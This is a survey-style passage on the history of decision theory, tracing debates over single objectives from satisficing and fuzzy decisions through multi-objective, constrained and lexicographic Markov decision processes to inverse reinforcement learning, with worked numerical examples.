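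With exponential utility of the discounted total, the risk-averse machine owner described earlier became less averse to risk as time passed, and the best action could depend on the date. If the owner instead applies the same risk parameter, θ = −0.5, at every step, and discounts by 0.9 after adjusting for risk, the rule for an endless process need not depend on the date. But the owner now cares about when information arrives. If a repair two steps away will cost either nothing or 8, with equal chances, the owner would pay about 0.1 to learn the cost one step sooner, even with no way to avoid it.

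Kreps and Porteus treated their theory as both descriptive and normative. As a description, it has had mixed results. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) cites a calculation by Larry Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki for a widely used version of the theory. With the parameters of one prominent financial model, consumers would give up about 30 per cent of lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which about 40 per cent of subjects did not care when risk was resolved. The amounts subjects would pay for early news were negatively correlated with the amounts the model predicted from their other choices.

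Economists use the model largely because it can separate a person's willingness to take risks from willingness to shift consumption between dates, which an expected discounted sum ties together. Kubler and colleagues explain that standard models cannot, in general, combine this separation with both consistent plans and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. They examine an alternative that keeps the separation and the indifference. It replaces each future date's uncertain consumption with the certain amount the consumer likes equally well, then takes a discounted sum. Except under special conditions on investment returns, a consumer with these preferences will want to revise the plan, as Strotz's consumer did. In their calibrated examples, the resulting losses range from very small to about 4 per cent of welfare.

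## Early doubts about a single measure of performance, 1955 to 1984

Koopmans, Kreps and Porteus assumed a decision-maker who could rank every option. Other researchers doubted that people facing hard problems have such a ranking, or could do the necessary calculations if they had one.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, saw the difficulty of applying a single measure of performance in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls that his economics books offered the simple solution of balancing the marginal returns of the two activities. The two managers could not do this because nobody could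 measure what an extra dollar produced in either use. They also disagreed about what a playground was, since one thought of it as a green oasis in a crowded city and the other as a place where children could play together with adult help.

### Selling a house

Simon's alternative to maximising became known as *satisficing*. The decision-maker sets an *aspiration level*, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. The formal version appeared in 1955 in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which set out to describe rational behaviour that people could manage with the information and computing power they have. He had written the first draft as a consultant to RAND, where Bellman was then developing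 dynamic programming.

Simon said there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of the classical theory when a choice is at all complex. He suggested, more tentatively, that simpler procedures might help with problems too large for any computer. As a rough test, he analysed two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position because he looked only for a clearly winning line.

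Simon's main example is a person selling a house, who considers 15,000 dollars acceptable and receives successive offers. Suppose that one offer arrives each day for four days, that each is equally likely to be 12,000, 14,000, 16,000 or 18,000, and that the seller must take the last one. A seller who knows all this can work backwards. The last offer is worth 15,000 on average, so the seller should accept 15,000 or more on the third day. Reaching the third day is therefore worth 16,000 on average, so that is the lowest price to accept on the second day. The same reasoning gives 16,500 for the first day and an expected sale price of 16,875. In an appendix to the 1955 article, Simon derived the rule that the seller should accept any offer at least as high as what they can expect to get by refusing.

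A seller who accepts the first offer of 15,000 or more gets 16,750 on average, only 125 less. If the market is worse than expected, with offers of 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000, neither seller does well, because both refuse every offer until the last day. Simon suggested that a seller without reliable probabilities would start with a high price and adjust it based on the offers received. A simple version of this rule starts at 15,000 and lowers the price by 2,000 after each refusal.

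| Seller's rule | Average price, better market | Average price, worse market |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the better market | 16,875 | 11,000 |
| Best rule for the worse market | 15,750 | 12,875 |
| Accept 15,000 or more | 16,750 | 11,000 |
| Start at 15,000 and lower by 2,000 a day | 16,375 | 12,500 |

The falling price is never the best rule, but it comes within 500 dollars of the best in both markets without using any probabilities.

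The economist George Stigler gave the optimiser's reply in 1961. Search has a cost, so a rational buyer or seller continues only until the expected gain from another look no longer exceeds its cost. If each further day in the better market costs the seller more than 300 dollars but less than 1,000, the seller does best by accepting exactly the same offers as one who settles for 15,000. Satisficing can therefore be a form of maximising when the objective includes the cost of search.

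Simon accepted the mathematics and pointed out that he had shown the same equivalence himself with a dynamic programming model of a house sale. He objected that the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation that was already too complicated. The reply works well for someone who buys used cars for a living and knows the range of prices. A seller who does not know which market the house is in could instead update the probabilities after each offer, as Blackwell's inspector did with shells. But that requires a probability for each market before the first offer. It also requires more calculation, and the model leaves out the effort of calculating.

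Simon thought people who give advice could reasonably either find the optimum of a simplified problem or find a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. He had taken the first approach with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth when they worked out how a factory should adjust its production and workforce as sales fluctuate. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule a simple linear formula that needed only the expected sales. The rule is optimal if the costs are quadratic, but Simon said it was at best satisfactory for the actual factory.

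### Requirements instead of a goal

The house seller has only one thing to measure. Simon also considered choices with several, such as a choice between two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. If the person has no common scale for these, the pay-off is a list of numbers, V₁, V₂ and so on. The person can still set a minimum kᵢ for each and look for an option with

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

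In his 1964 article "On the Concept of Organizational Goal", Simon applied this idea to organisations. A firm has to keep its customers, employees and owners, and each group will leave if it gets too little in return for what it contributes. An acceptable plan must therefore meet a set of requirements, and Simon thought it more accurate to call the whole set the goal than to single out one requirement. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a firm must earn at least a critical amount of profit, but beyond that it gives priority to other aims.

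Simon illustrated the point with the diet problem, a standard exercise in linear programming. Suppose a farmer needs a feed with at least 9 units of protein and 8 of energy. A kilo of grain costs 4 and contains 1 unit of protein and 2 of energy. A kilo of soya costs 7 and contains 3 units of protein and 1 of energy. The cheapest mixture is 3 kilos of grain and 2 of soya, for 26. In this formulation, minimising cost is the goal and nutrition is a constraint. A farmer who instead sets a budget of 26, requires at least 8 units of energy and maximises protein will buy the same mixture.

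An optimiser can answer that every constraint has a price. Raising the protein requirement from 9 to 10 raises the cost of the cheapest feed by 2, to 28, so the last unit of protein costs 2. A unit of energy costs 1 by the same calculation. A farmer who thinks the last unit of protein is worth less than 2 should lower the requirement. Arrow, Harris and Marschak had argued similarly that a tolerated risk of running out of stock implies a penalty for running out.

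However, the prices depend on the requirements, so they cannot justify them. They also cannot always replace the requirements. With protein priced at 2 and energy at 1, the nutrition in a kilo of grain is worth 4 and the nutrition in a kilo of soya is worth 7, which is what each feed costs. A farmer who knew only these prices would have no reason to prefer one mixture to another, or to buying no feed at all.

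Fixed prices can also be misleading when a decision has large effects. Pruzan (1966), in *Measures of Performance for "Significant" Planning Problems*, points out that a rate of exchange between two benefits assumes that everything else stays roughly the same. A small road improvement may add about the same value whatever local industry does, but a large new highway may be nearly worthless unless industry grows enough to use it. No fixed price per kilometre would therefore be right for both.

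Pruzan, himself an operations researcher, did not think satisficing was the answer. He argued that a company aiming to raise sales by 30 per cent in five years treats every result above that target as equally good and every result below it as infinitely bad. This is a fair criticism of a fixed target, but it applies less to Simon's aspiration levels, which fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

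### Optimal by definition

Engineers had similar doubts. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener had shown how to design the best possible filter for separating a signal from noise, and other engineers began looking for optimal designs. In March 1958 Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, warned his colleagues in an editorial called "What Is Optimal?" not to "make a fetish of optimality". An engineer picks a performance criterion, finds the design that scores best and then trusts it too much, although it is best only by that criterion, which leaves out everything else that matters about the design. Zadeh thought that when the relevant probabilities are unknown, the most one could reasonably expect was a rule that picks out a set of good designs.

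The simplest reply is to improve the criterion. If a filter is too expensive, the engineer can subtract its cost from its score. This works when the engineer can measure what the criterion left out and decide how much it should count, but Zadeh's objection went further. Bart Kosko writes in *Remembering Lotfi Zadeh* (2018) that Zadeh, in a 1963 note, rejected the assumption that one number can measure a system's performance and replaced the complete ranking of systems with a partial one. Kosko credits the note with starting a large literature on methods for handling several objectives.

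Suppose that an engineer compares three controllers for a machine by how quickly they settle and how much energy they use:

- A takes 2 seconds and 10 joules.
- B takes 4 seconds and 6 joules.
- C takes 5 seconds and 11 joules.

Systems A and B both beat C on speed and energy, but neither beats the other on both. A partial ranking therefore does not order A and B. Zadeh called a system *noninferior* if no other available system is better, so A and B are both noninferior. If the ranking is complete, a noninferior system is optimal.

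But the engineer can install only one controller, and an optimiser will say that this choice settles the matter. Choosing A means using 4 more joules to save 2 seconds, so a second must be worth at least 2 joules. A partial ranking can also always be completed without contradiction, since the engineer can put A above B or B above A and keep C last.

The argument is useful when an engineer makes many similar choices. An engineer who spends 2 joules to save a second on one machine but refuses to spend 1 joule to save a second on an identical machine is wasting either time or energy. For a single choice, the argument depends on the engineer having had an exchange rate between time and energy before choosing, but an engineer could also have installed A because of a coin toss.

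A slight improvement to one option can distinguish a tie from a missing comparison. Suppose B is improved to 5.9 joules. If A and B had been equal, the improved B would be better than A, and the engineer should switch to it. If the engineer still cannot say which is better, the two were never equal, and no single score can represent the engineer's judgments. An optimiser may still advise the engineer to adopt an exchange rate, but that advice prescribes how to compare the options and needs its own justification.

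### Goals with blurred edges

Zadeh introduced *fuzzy sets* in 1965. An element can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas it is either in an ordinary set or not. Bellman and Zadeh (1970) applied the idea to decisions in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*. They considered goals and constraints without sharp boundaries, such as a requirement that the cost should not be "substantially higher" than some figure.

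Let μ_G(x) be the degree to which option x meets the goal and μ_C(x) the degree to which it meets the constraint. Bellman and Zadeh defined the decision as the fuzzy set of options that meet both, with

μ_D(x) = min{ μ_G(x), μ_C(x) }

and recommended an option for which μ_D is as large as possible. Goals and constraints enter the formula in the same way, much as Simon had suggested they should.

Suppose a firm wants a much larger warehouse at a cost not substantially above its budget. A medium warehouse meets the goal to degree 0.5 and the constraint to degree 0.7, and a large one meets them to degrees 0.9 and 0.4. Each warehouse's score is the lower of its two degrees. The medium warehouse scores 0.5 and the large one 0.4, so the firm should build the medium one.

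The method also works for a sequence of decisions. Let μₙ(x) be the highest degree to which the decision-maker can satisfy everything from state x with n steps left. If action u leads to state x′,

μₙ(x) = maxᵤ min{ μ_C(u), μₙ₋₁(x′) }

and μ₀ is the degree to which the final state meets the goal. This is Bellman's recursion with a minimum in place of a sum, which Mitten's conditions allow.

μ_D is an objective function, so an optimiser has little reason to object to it. The inputs have blurred boundaries, but the output is one number to maximise. That number depends heavily on how the firm sets its degrees. If the firm squares every degree of the goal, the warehouses stay in the same order on that goal. But the medium warehouse now scores 0.25 overall and the large one still scores 0.4, so the firm should build the large one. Taking the average of the two original degrees instead of the minimum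 also favours the large warehouse. Bellman and Zadeh's method removes the need for a sharp budget limit, but the firm must still compare a shortfall in space with an excess in cost.

### When nobody agrees on the problem

In the 1973 article "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber argued that social planning lacks the definite problem that optimisers usually take for granted. They called planning problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of chess and most of mathematics, where a player or mathematician knows the aim and can tell when the work is finished.

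Rittel and Webber's main example was poverty. A planner who thinks of it as low income will look for its causes, which may include a weak regional economy or a lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem extends to the schools, and perhaps to health. Each account of the problem suggests a solution, so the planner cannot state the problem neutrally before searching for the best answer. The search also has no natural end. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and decide that the plan is good enough.

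Rittel and Webber argued that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and that people with different values judge them differently. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, some constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber considered constructing these the wicked part of the work, and held that the most important decisions are made before the search for an optimum begins.

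A supporter of optimisation can reply that a city makes trade-offs whether or not it states them. Suppose a city spends 1 million dollars to prevent one death at a dangerous junction but refuses to spend 200,000 dollars to prevent one at another. If there were five junctions like the second, the same million could prevent five deaths. Calculating the value of a life implied by each decision reveals the waste, even if people disagree about the correct value.

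The reply is weaker when the groups in a city want different things. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on a park, a road and a clinic. The first ranks them park, road, clinic; the second road, clinic, park; and the third clinic, park, road. Two of the three groups prefer the park to the road, two prefer the road to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. No assignment of one number to each project fits all three majority votes, so an observer who infers the city's objective from one of those votes is assuming that the city has an objective.

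Pruzan had avoided this difficulty by defining a decision-maker as one person or a group that agreed on its utility function. People who disagreed each had a separate decision problem. Even a single decision-maker, he thought, would struggle to value a situation far removed from the present. He mentioned an underground railway then being considered in Denmark, which might take 5 years to analyse and 20 to build, and then run for 100.

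He proposed starting with a simple utility function, finding the plan that maximises it and simulating the results. The decision-maker points out whatever looks undesirable, the analyst changes the function, and they repeat this until changing the function no longer changes the plan. This is a better reply to Rittel and Webber than an appeal to revealed trade-offs, because it lets people discover their objective as they work. It still requires someone with the authority to say which results are undesirable, and a simulation that includes those results. The plan may also stop changing because the decision-maker has overlooked something.

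In a passage of his 1984 autobiography that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman writes that the classical theory of control assumes we understand cause and effect, know the objective and how long the process will last, and can measure the state as accurately as we like. He says mathematics and computers cannot solve the important problems of society because we do not know how to describe social systems or predict the consequences of decisions, and "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably ...".

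Bellman nevertheless describes starting with simple processes and adding uncertainty stage by stage, and he mentions the slow development of new methods for "fuzzy" problems. Those methods can represent a planner's doubt about how much a new road may reasonably cost, but they cannot determine whether the planner should also take into account the wishes of people whose homes are in its way.

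## Decisions with several objectives or constraints, 1965 to 2026

A 1976 US law required fishery managers to consider biological, social and economic factors when setting quotas. These factors often conflicted. Off California, the fleet earned money by catching northern anchovy, while anglers and other groups wanted more of the fish left in the sea. Mendelssohn (1980), in *Pareto Optimal Policies for Harvesting with Multiple Objectives*, therefore gave each period a list of rewards, one for each group, instead of a single number.

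An MDP with such *vector rewards* adds up each objective separately, so a policy's return is also a list. For example, an agency might have three policies with certain results, which give the fleet and the anglers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) points respectively. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or "noninferior" in Zadeh's terms, if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, but the agency can follow only one.

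### What weights can find

*Scalarisation* turns several objectives into one number, most simply by a weighted sum. With a weight of w on the fleet and 1 − w on the anglers, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never scores highest. An agency that tried every weight would find only the two extremes and might conclude that there was no compromise. If the middle policy gave (6, 6) instead, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, because (6, 6) lies above the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), while (4, 4) lies below it.

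Weighted sums are still attractive because the weighted sum of the rewards at each step is an ordinary reward, so Bellman's equation applies unchanged. Mendelssohn also pointed out that the weights act as relative prices. In his models, each group's benefit has diminishing returns, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of weights.

The objectives must also share a discount factor. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that if they do not, there may be no fixed rule that comes close to the best total, even in a finite model. For example, the agency might at every step give either 1 point to the fleet, discounted at 0.5, or half a point to the anglers, discounted at 0.9. The fleet's point counts as 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the first three steps, and the anglers' half point as 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. The best plan favours the fleet for two steps and the anglers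 from then on, for a total of 5.55, while a rule that ignores the date gets at most 5.

### Keeping every Pareto-optimal return

One can calculate all the Pareto-optimal returns and choose among them afterwards, instead of fixing weights in advance. Brown and Strauch (1964) showed that dynamic programming does not need a complete ranking of outcomes. Their *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices*, a RAND memorandum that became a journal article in 1965, proved that for a class of problems with partially ordered outcomes, optimal policies exist and the principle of optimality holds.

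Douglas White gave a recursion for MDPs in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). It stores a set of returns for each state where Bellman's equation stores one number. Let Uₜ(s) be the set for state s at step t. For each action, White picked one return v(s′) from the set of every possible next state, averaged these returns by their probabilities and added the immediate reward. He did this for every combination of picks, pooled the results for all actions and kept only the Pareto-optimal ones (PO):

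Uₜ(s) = PO( ⋃ₐ { R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) : v(s′) ∈ Uₜ₊₁(s′) } )

With one objective, each set contains a single number and this is Bellman's equation.

The final sorting is necessary because continuations that are Pareto-optimal in their own states can combine into a policy that is not. Suppose the agency is equally likely to reach either of two states, and all three policies are available in each. In either state (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal. But choosing it in both states gives an average of (4, 4), while choosing (10, 0) in one and (0, 10) in the other gives (5, 5).

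Mendelssohn overlooked this. He wrote that after an efficient first decision a manager could follow any efficient policy, so the weights on the groups could shift over time. Suppose the fleet and the anglers share a quota of 100 tonnes a year, and each group's yearly benefit is the square root of its share in tonnes. Giving everything to the fleet in one year and to the anglers in the next brings each group a total benefit of 10, but an equal split in both years brings each about 14.1. Mendelssohn defended shifting weights partly as a way to compensate a group that had been unlucky. That aim is sensible, but it concerns the outcome of a particular run, which expected returns do not measure.

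Four decades later, Mifrani (2023) demonstrated a subtler fault in White's equation in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*. Suppose both of the agency's states lead to the same third state, and the agency chooses among the three policies only there. The equation then gives five returns: (10, 0), (7, 2), (5, 5), (2, 7) and (0, 10). To average (5, 5), the agency must choose (10, 0) after one route and (0, 10) after the other, although it is in the same state both times. White considered only policies that depend on the current state and the date. Without randomising, such policies can produce only the original three returns, so the equation includes three returns they cannot produce and omits (4, 4), which they can produce. This problem does not arise with a single objective, because the same continuation is best whatever the route.

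Mifrani's own counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions. A search of all 64 policies found six Pareto-optimal returns, but White's equation gave 13. When Mifrani allowed policies to remember past states, a search of 16,384 policies found exactly those 13. The equation is also correct for White's policies if nothing is random or if there are at most two decisions.

A more practical problem is that the sets can be very large. If the agency gives 1 point to either group at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 different totals. If the number of points doubles at every step, each sequence gives a different total and all 1,024 are Pareto-optimal. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, show that discounting can have the same effect, and that in an endless process the set can be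 infinite.

They also tested a grid in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches, and goes astray on up to one move in five. The grid had 6 Pareto-optimal returns with three columns, 56 with four, 3,542 with five and 34,243 with six. The program could not finish seven columns in 96 hours. It used a backward recursion, so by Mifrani's result some of these returns may require a policy with memory. Rounding to the nearest 0.02 reduced the six-column set to 143 returns with almost no loss of quality, and made the full ten-column grid manageable.

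Randomising can reduce the work further. Henig proved in *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) that the Pareto-optimal returns of an MDP all lie within the smallest convex shape that contains the returns of its stationary policies. For example, if the agency gives away 1 point at every step for ever and discounts at 0.5, the infinitely many Pareto-optimal totals all lie on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The agency can achieve any of these totals on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between always favouring the fleet and always favouring the anglers. Mandow and colleagues note that such mixtures may be unacceptable for ethical reasons.

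Robots have too many states for exact methods. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) start from policies already trained on one objective each, such as speed or saving energy. Their method finds a gap between the available trade-offs, then trains a new policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more influence to those that score highly on a weighted combination of the existing policies' value estimates. On five simulated control tasks, it produced sets of policies comparable to those of established methods. The paper reports that those methods used up to 1,000 times as many samples, though its abstract implies an even larger saving.

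### Judging the average or the run

Suppose the agency thinks a policy is useless if either group gets nothing, and so multiplies the two returns. Then (4, 4) scores 16 and each extreme scores 0. The agency could also toss a fair coin to choose between the extremes. On average this gives each group 5, and the product of the averages is 25. But whichever way the coin lands, one group gets nothing, so the score is 0.

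Whether the toss is the best policy or a useless one depends on when the agency applies its utility function u. If G is the list of returns from a run, there are two criteria:

- *Utility of expected return*, u(E[G]), averages the returns first. The toss scores 25.
- *Expected utility of return*, E[u(G)], scores each run and then averages the scores. The toss scores 0.

Researchers usually call the first "scalarised expected return" (SER) and the second "expected scalarised return" (ESR). For a weighted sum they are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

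Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give examples of where each fits. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably look at average speed and power use. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the result of that treatment. For the fishery, the choice depends largely on how often the agency tosses the coin. Over 100 seasons with a new toss each season, both groups will almost certainly end up near 500 points, more than the 400 each would get from (4, 4). Judging by the average makes little sense if one toss settles the matter for a generation.

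The first criterion is also objectionable in principle, because under it the agency prefers (4, 4) to either extreme but prefers a coin toss between the extremes to (4, 4), which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. A defender can answer that the toss gives each group a fair chance, which neither extreme does. This treats fairness as a property of the procedure, so the agency must then decide whether a fair chance is worth anything to the group that loses.

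*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses an example much like this one to explain that the two criteria also create different difficulties for dynamic programming. When the agency judges averages, the value of helping the anglers in one state depends on how well the policy treats them everywhere else, so improving one state at a time no longer works. The best policy may also have to randomise. When the agency judges each run, the best action may depend on what each group has received so far, so the state must be augmented to record those amounts.

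### Limits in place of weights

The agency might instead require at least 4 points for the anglers and maximize the fleet's score. If it must pick a single option, it picks (4, 4), which no choice of weights would select. If it can choose at random, a 60 per cent chance of (10, 0) and a 40 per cent chance of (0, 10) gives the anglers the required 4 points on average and the fleet 6.

An MDP with limits of this kind is a *constrained MDP*. One can solve it as a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are not values but visit counts: x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the decision-maker takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If c(s, a) is the amount of the limited quantity that each visit uses up and C is the limit, the problem is to

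maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ C and x(s, a) ≥ 0

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second line says that visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. To recover the policy, divide x(s, a) by the total for all actions in s, which gives the probability of choosing a. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) extends the linear-programming approach to vector rewards in processes of fixed length.

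Say that each repair of the two-state machine produces toxic waste, and that a permit limits the discounted number of repairs to 2. (Discounting makes later waste count for less, which is mathematically convenient but hard to justify.) The machine starts worn, and γ is 0.9. Let y be the discounted number of repairs and z the discounted number of times the owner runs the machine while it is worn. The owner runs a good machine once after each repair, which contributes 0.9y. For the worn state, the balance of visits is

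y + z = 1 + 0.9z + 0.81y

so z = 10 − 1.9y. The return is −4y + 10 × 0.9y + 2z, which simplifies to 20 + 1.2y. Always repairing would mean about 5.3 discounted repairs and a return of 26.3, but the permit allows only 2, for a return of 22.4.

Without randomising, a fixed policy must either never repair, which does not use the full permit, or always repair, which exceeds it. The best fixed policy is to repair a worn machine with a probability of 2/8.2, or about 24 per cent, at each decision. With one limit, an optimal policy needs to randomise in only one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. Such a policy may still randomise indefinitely, and the paper also constructs optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the randomising in any run.

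The 1.2 in the formula is the constraint's *multiplier*, or price, because permission for one more discounted repair would raise the return by 1.2. An owner who ignored the permit but paid an extra 1.2 for every repair would get a return of 20 from either repairing or running, so the multiplier, like the farmer's prices for protein and energy, cannot replace the limit.

A limit on an expected total can also allow large violations. The owner could choose at random, once at the start, to always repair (with a probability of 38 per cent) or never repair. This too averages 2 repairs and returns 22.4, but more than a third of the time the owner produces over twice the permitted waste. If the permit applies to every run, the state has to include the number of repairs made so far.

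### Strict priorities

A *lexicographic* objective ranks the goals by priority, as the convoy commander did by considering cost only to break ties. In a discounted MDP with two goals, this takes two passes. The first pass finds the actions in each state that are optimal for the first goal, and the second solves the problem for the second goal using only those actions.

Ranking the goals avoids setting an exchange rate between them, but the second goal hardly ever matters. Suppose the machine's owner puts money first and wants as few repairs as possible second. At a discount factor of 0.75, both policies return 8 from the worn state, so the owner leaves the machine worn. At 0.76, repairing returns about 0.2 more, so the owner repairs for ever, however much waste the repairs produce. An agency that put the fleet first would likewise choose (10, 0) over (9.99, 10).

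Preferences that put the fleet strictly before the anglers violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no gain for the anglers can make up for even a tiny risk to the fleet. In a finite MDP, as with the convoy, a strict priority has the same effect as giving the first goal a large enough weight.

Treating small differences in the first goal as ties softens the priority, but it can make preferences cyclic. Suppose the agency ignores differences of up to 0.5 for the fleet and compares (10, 0), (9.6, 1) and (9.2, 2). It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but it prefers the first to the third because a difference of 0.8 is too large to ignore.

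Measuring the tolerance from the best available policy removes the cycle, and the agency then chooses (9.6, 1). But if (10, 0), which it had not chosen, becomes unavailable, the best figure for the fleet falls to 9.6 and the agency switches to (9.2, 2). A fixed minimum of 9.5 for the fleet avoids both problems, but it turns the priority into a constraint, and someone has to justify choosing 9.5.

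### Non-linear utility in learning systems

Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in one formula, G(E[F(R)]). R is the list of returns from a run, F converts it into one or more scores, and G combines the average scores. If F leaves the returns unchanged, the formula gives the utility of expected return, and if G adds the scores, it gives the expected utility of return. Their algorithm rewards each step by the resulting change in F. For example, if F is the product of the totals, a run that brings (4, 0) and then (0, 4) has a product of 0 after the first step and 16 after the second, so the two rewards are 0 and 16. These rewards always add up to the run's score, so standard methods work once the state includes the totals. For a non-linear G, the algorithm optimises visit frequencies, as the linear programme does, but estimates them from a fixed set of recorded data.

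In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) pointed out that putting past rewards in the state has a practical drawback that researchers had overlooked. If a program's policy depends on the rewards received so far, the program needs the reward signal for as long as it operates. An ordinary program's policy depends on the state alone, so its operators can switch the signal off once it has finished learning.

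In their example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the program then chooses one of the same two rewards. Utility is the smaller of the two components' totals. A program that can use the first reward in making its choice picks the other one and always scores 4. A program that can't will pick the same reward again half the time, scoring 0, so it averages 2.

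Supplying rewards is easy in a video game, but engineers sometimes train robots with thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors that would be expensive to install wherever the robots work. The problem does not arise if nothing is random or if rewards come only at the end of a run, because the state then determines the total reward so far.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. Its predictions cannot fully replace the actual rewards, because the best prediction for the first step is the average, (2, 2), which does not help with the second choice. If another first action always leads to (3, 3), a program without access to its actual rewards in use should take that action and score 3. They therefore recommend that a program that will rely on predicted rewards in use should also train on them.

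Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need utility to be measured over several timescales. They simulated three workers of different skill who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. If each worker stays on the task that suits their skill, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days, above the monthly threshold.

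A program that scored only daily harm mostly kept the workers where they were. A second, which scored each month as a whole, rotated them and kept all three near 400. A third, which scored average monthly doses, protected two workers but overexposed the least experienced. A fourth, which multiplied all three scores, overexposed that worker even more.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which someone looking only at daily or monthly scores might miss. The experiment used only three training runs per method and a different algorithm for each criterion, so the criteria may not explain all the differences. The form of the utility function probably matters too. Far above the threshold, a further dose hardly lowers a worker's score, so the program receives little penalty for concentrating the harm on one person.

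All these methods require the objectives and the utility function to be supplied in advance. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, try to infer a vector reward from people's judgments. In the usual procedure, a person compares two recorded runs and says which is better, and a program fits a single reward to the answers. Researchers often discard pairs that the person cannot rank.

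Drago and colleagues instead let a person comparing two runs give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Allowing the last answer means giving up the completeness axiom. That answer suggests that one run is better on one objective and worse on another, for example faster but less safe. The person does not have to name the objectives, but the designer must decide in advance how many there are.

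Fitting this model is harder than fitting one with a single reward. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer when the first run is much faster but less safe, and when it is much slower but safer, but not when the runs are equal on both. The fitting error for that answer is therefore low in the first two cases and higher in the third. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with this behavior can have a convex error function, so a program that improves its fit step by step may stop at a solution that is not the best.

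## Do organisms and other complex systems maximise one thing? 1964 to 2026

An engineer designing a controller starts with an objective and looks for a policy, whereas an observer describing an existing system has to infer the objective from the policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, called this the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every objective for which a given control law is optimal.

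### Working backwards from behaviour

Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. Suppose a vehicle is a distance x off course and drifts further away at a rate equal to x. The controller pushes it back at a rate kx, where k is a fixed gain, and we suspect that it minimises

∫ (q x² + u²) dt

where u is the push and q is the weight on being off course. For positive q, the best gain is k = 1 + √(1 + q), which we can turn round to get q = k(k − 2). A controller with a gain of 3 therefore behaves as if q were 3. A gain of 1.5 also brings the vehicle back on course, but it is not optimal for any positive q. The claim that a controller minimises a loss of this form can therefore be false, which makes it worth testing.

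The claim loses this virtue if the observer may choose any form of loss. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law of this kind is optimal for some quadratic loss that includes the product of state and control. For the gain of 1.5, one such loss is (u + 1.5x)², with u now negative when the push is towards the course. This loss is zero, its minimum, whenever the controller follows its own law, u = −1.5x. Similarly, the loss (u + 0.5x)² makes a gain of 0.5 "optimal", although the vehicle then drifts away for ever.

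Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the inverse problem to MDPs and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Consider again the foreman who repairs the machine whenever it is worn. Let a good machine earn g, a repair cost c and a worn machine earn w. With a discount factor of 0.9, repairing is optimal if

0.9g − c ≥ 1.9w

The original figures of 10, 4 and 2 satisfy this, but so do countless others, including zero for all three, which makes every policy optimal. Another solution gives a reward of 1 for each action the foreman takes and 0 for any other, so the foreman collects the largest possible return. An observer could write a reward in the same way for any fixed policy, even a foolish one, and that policy would also be optimal.

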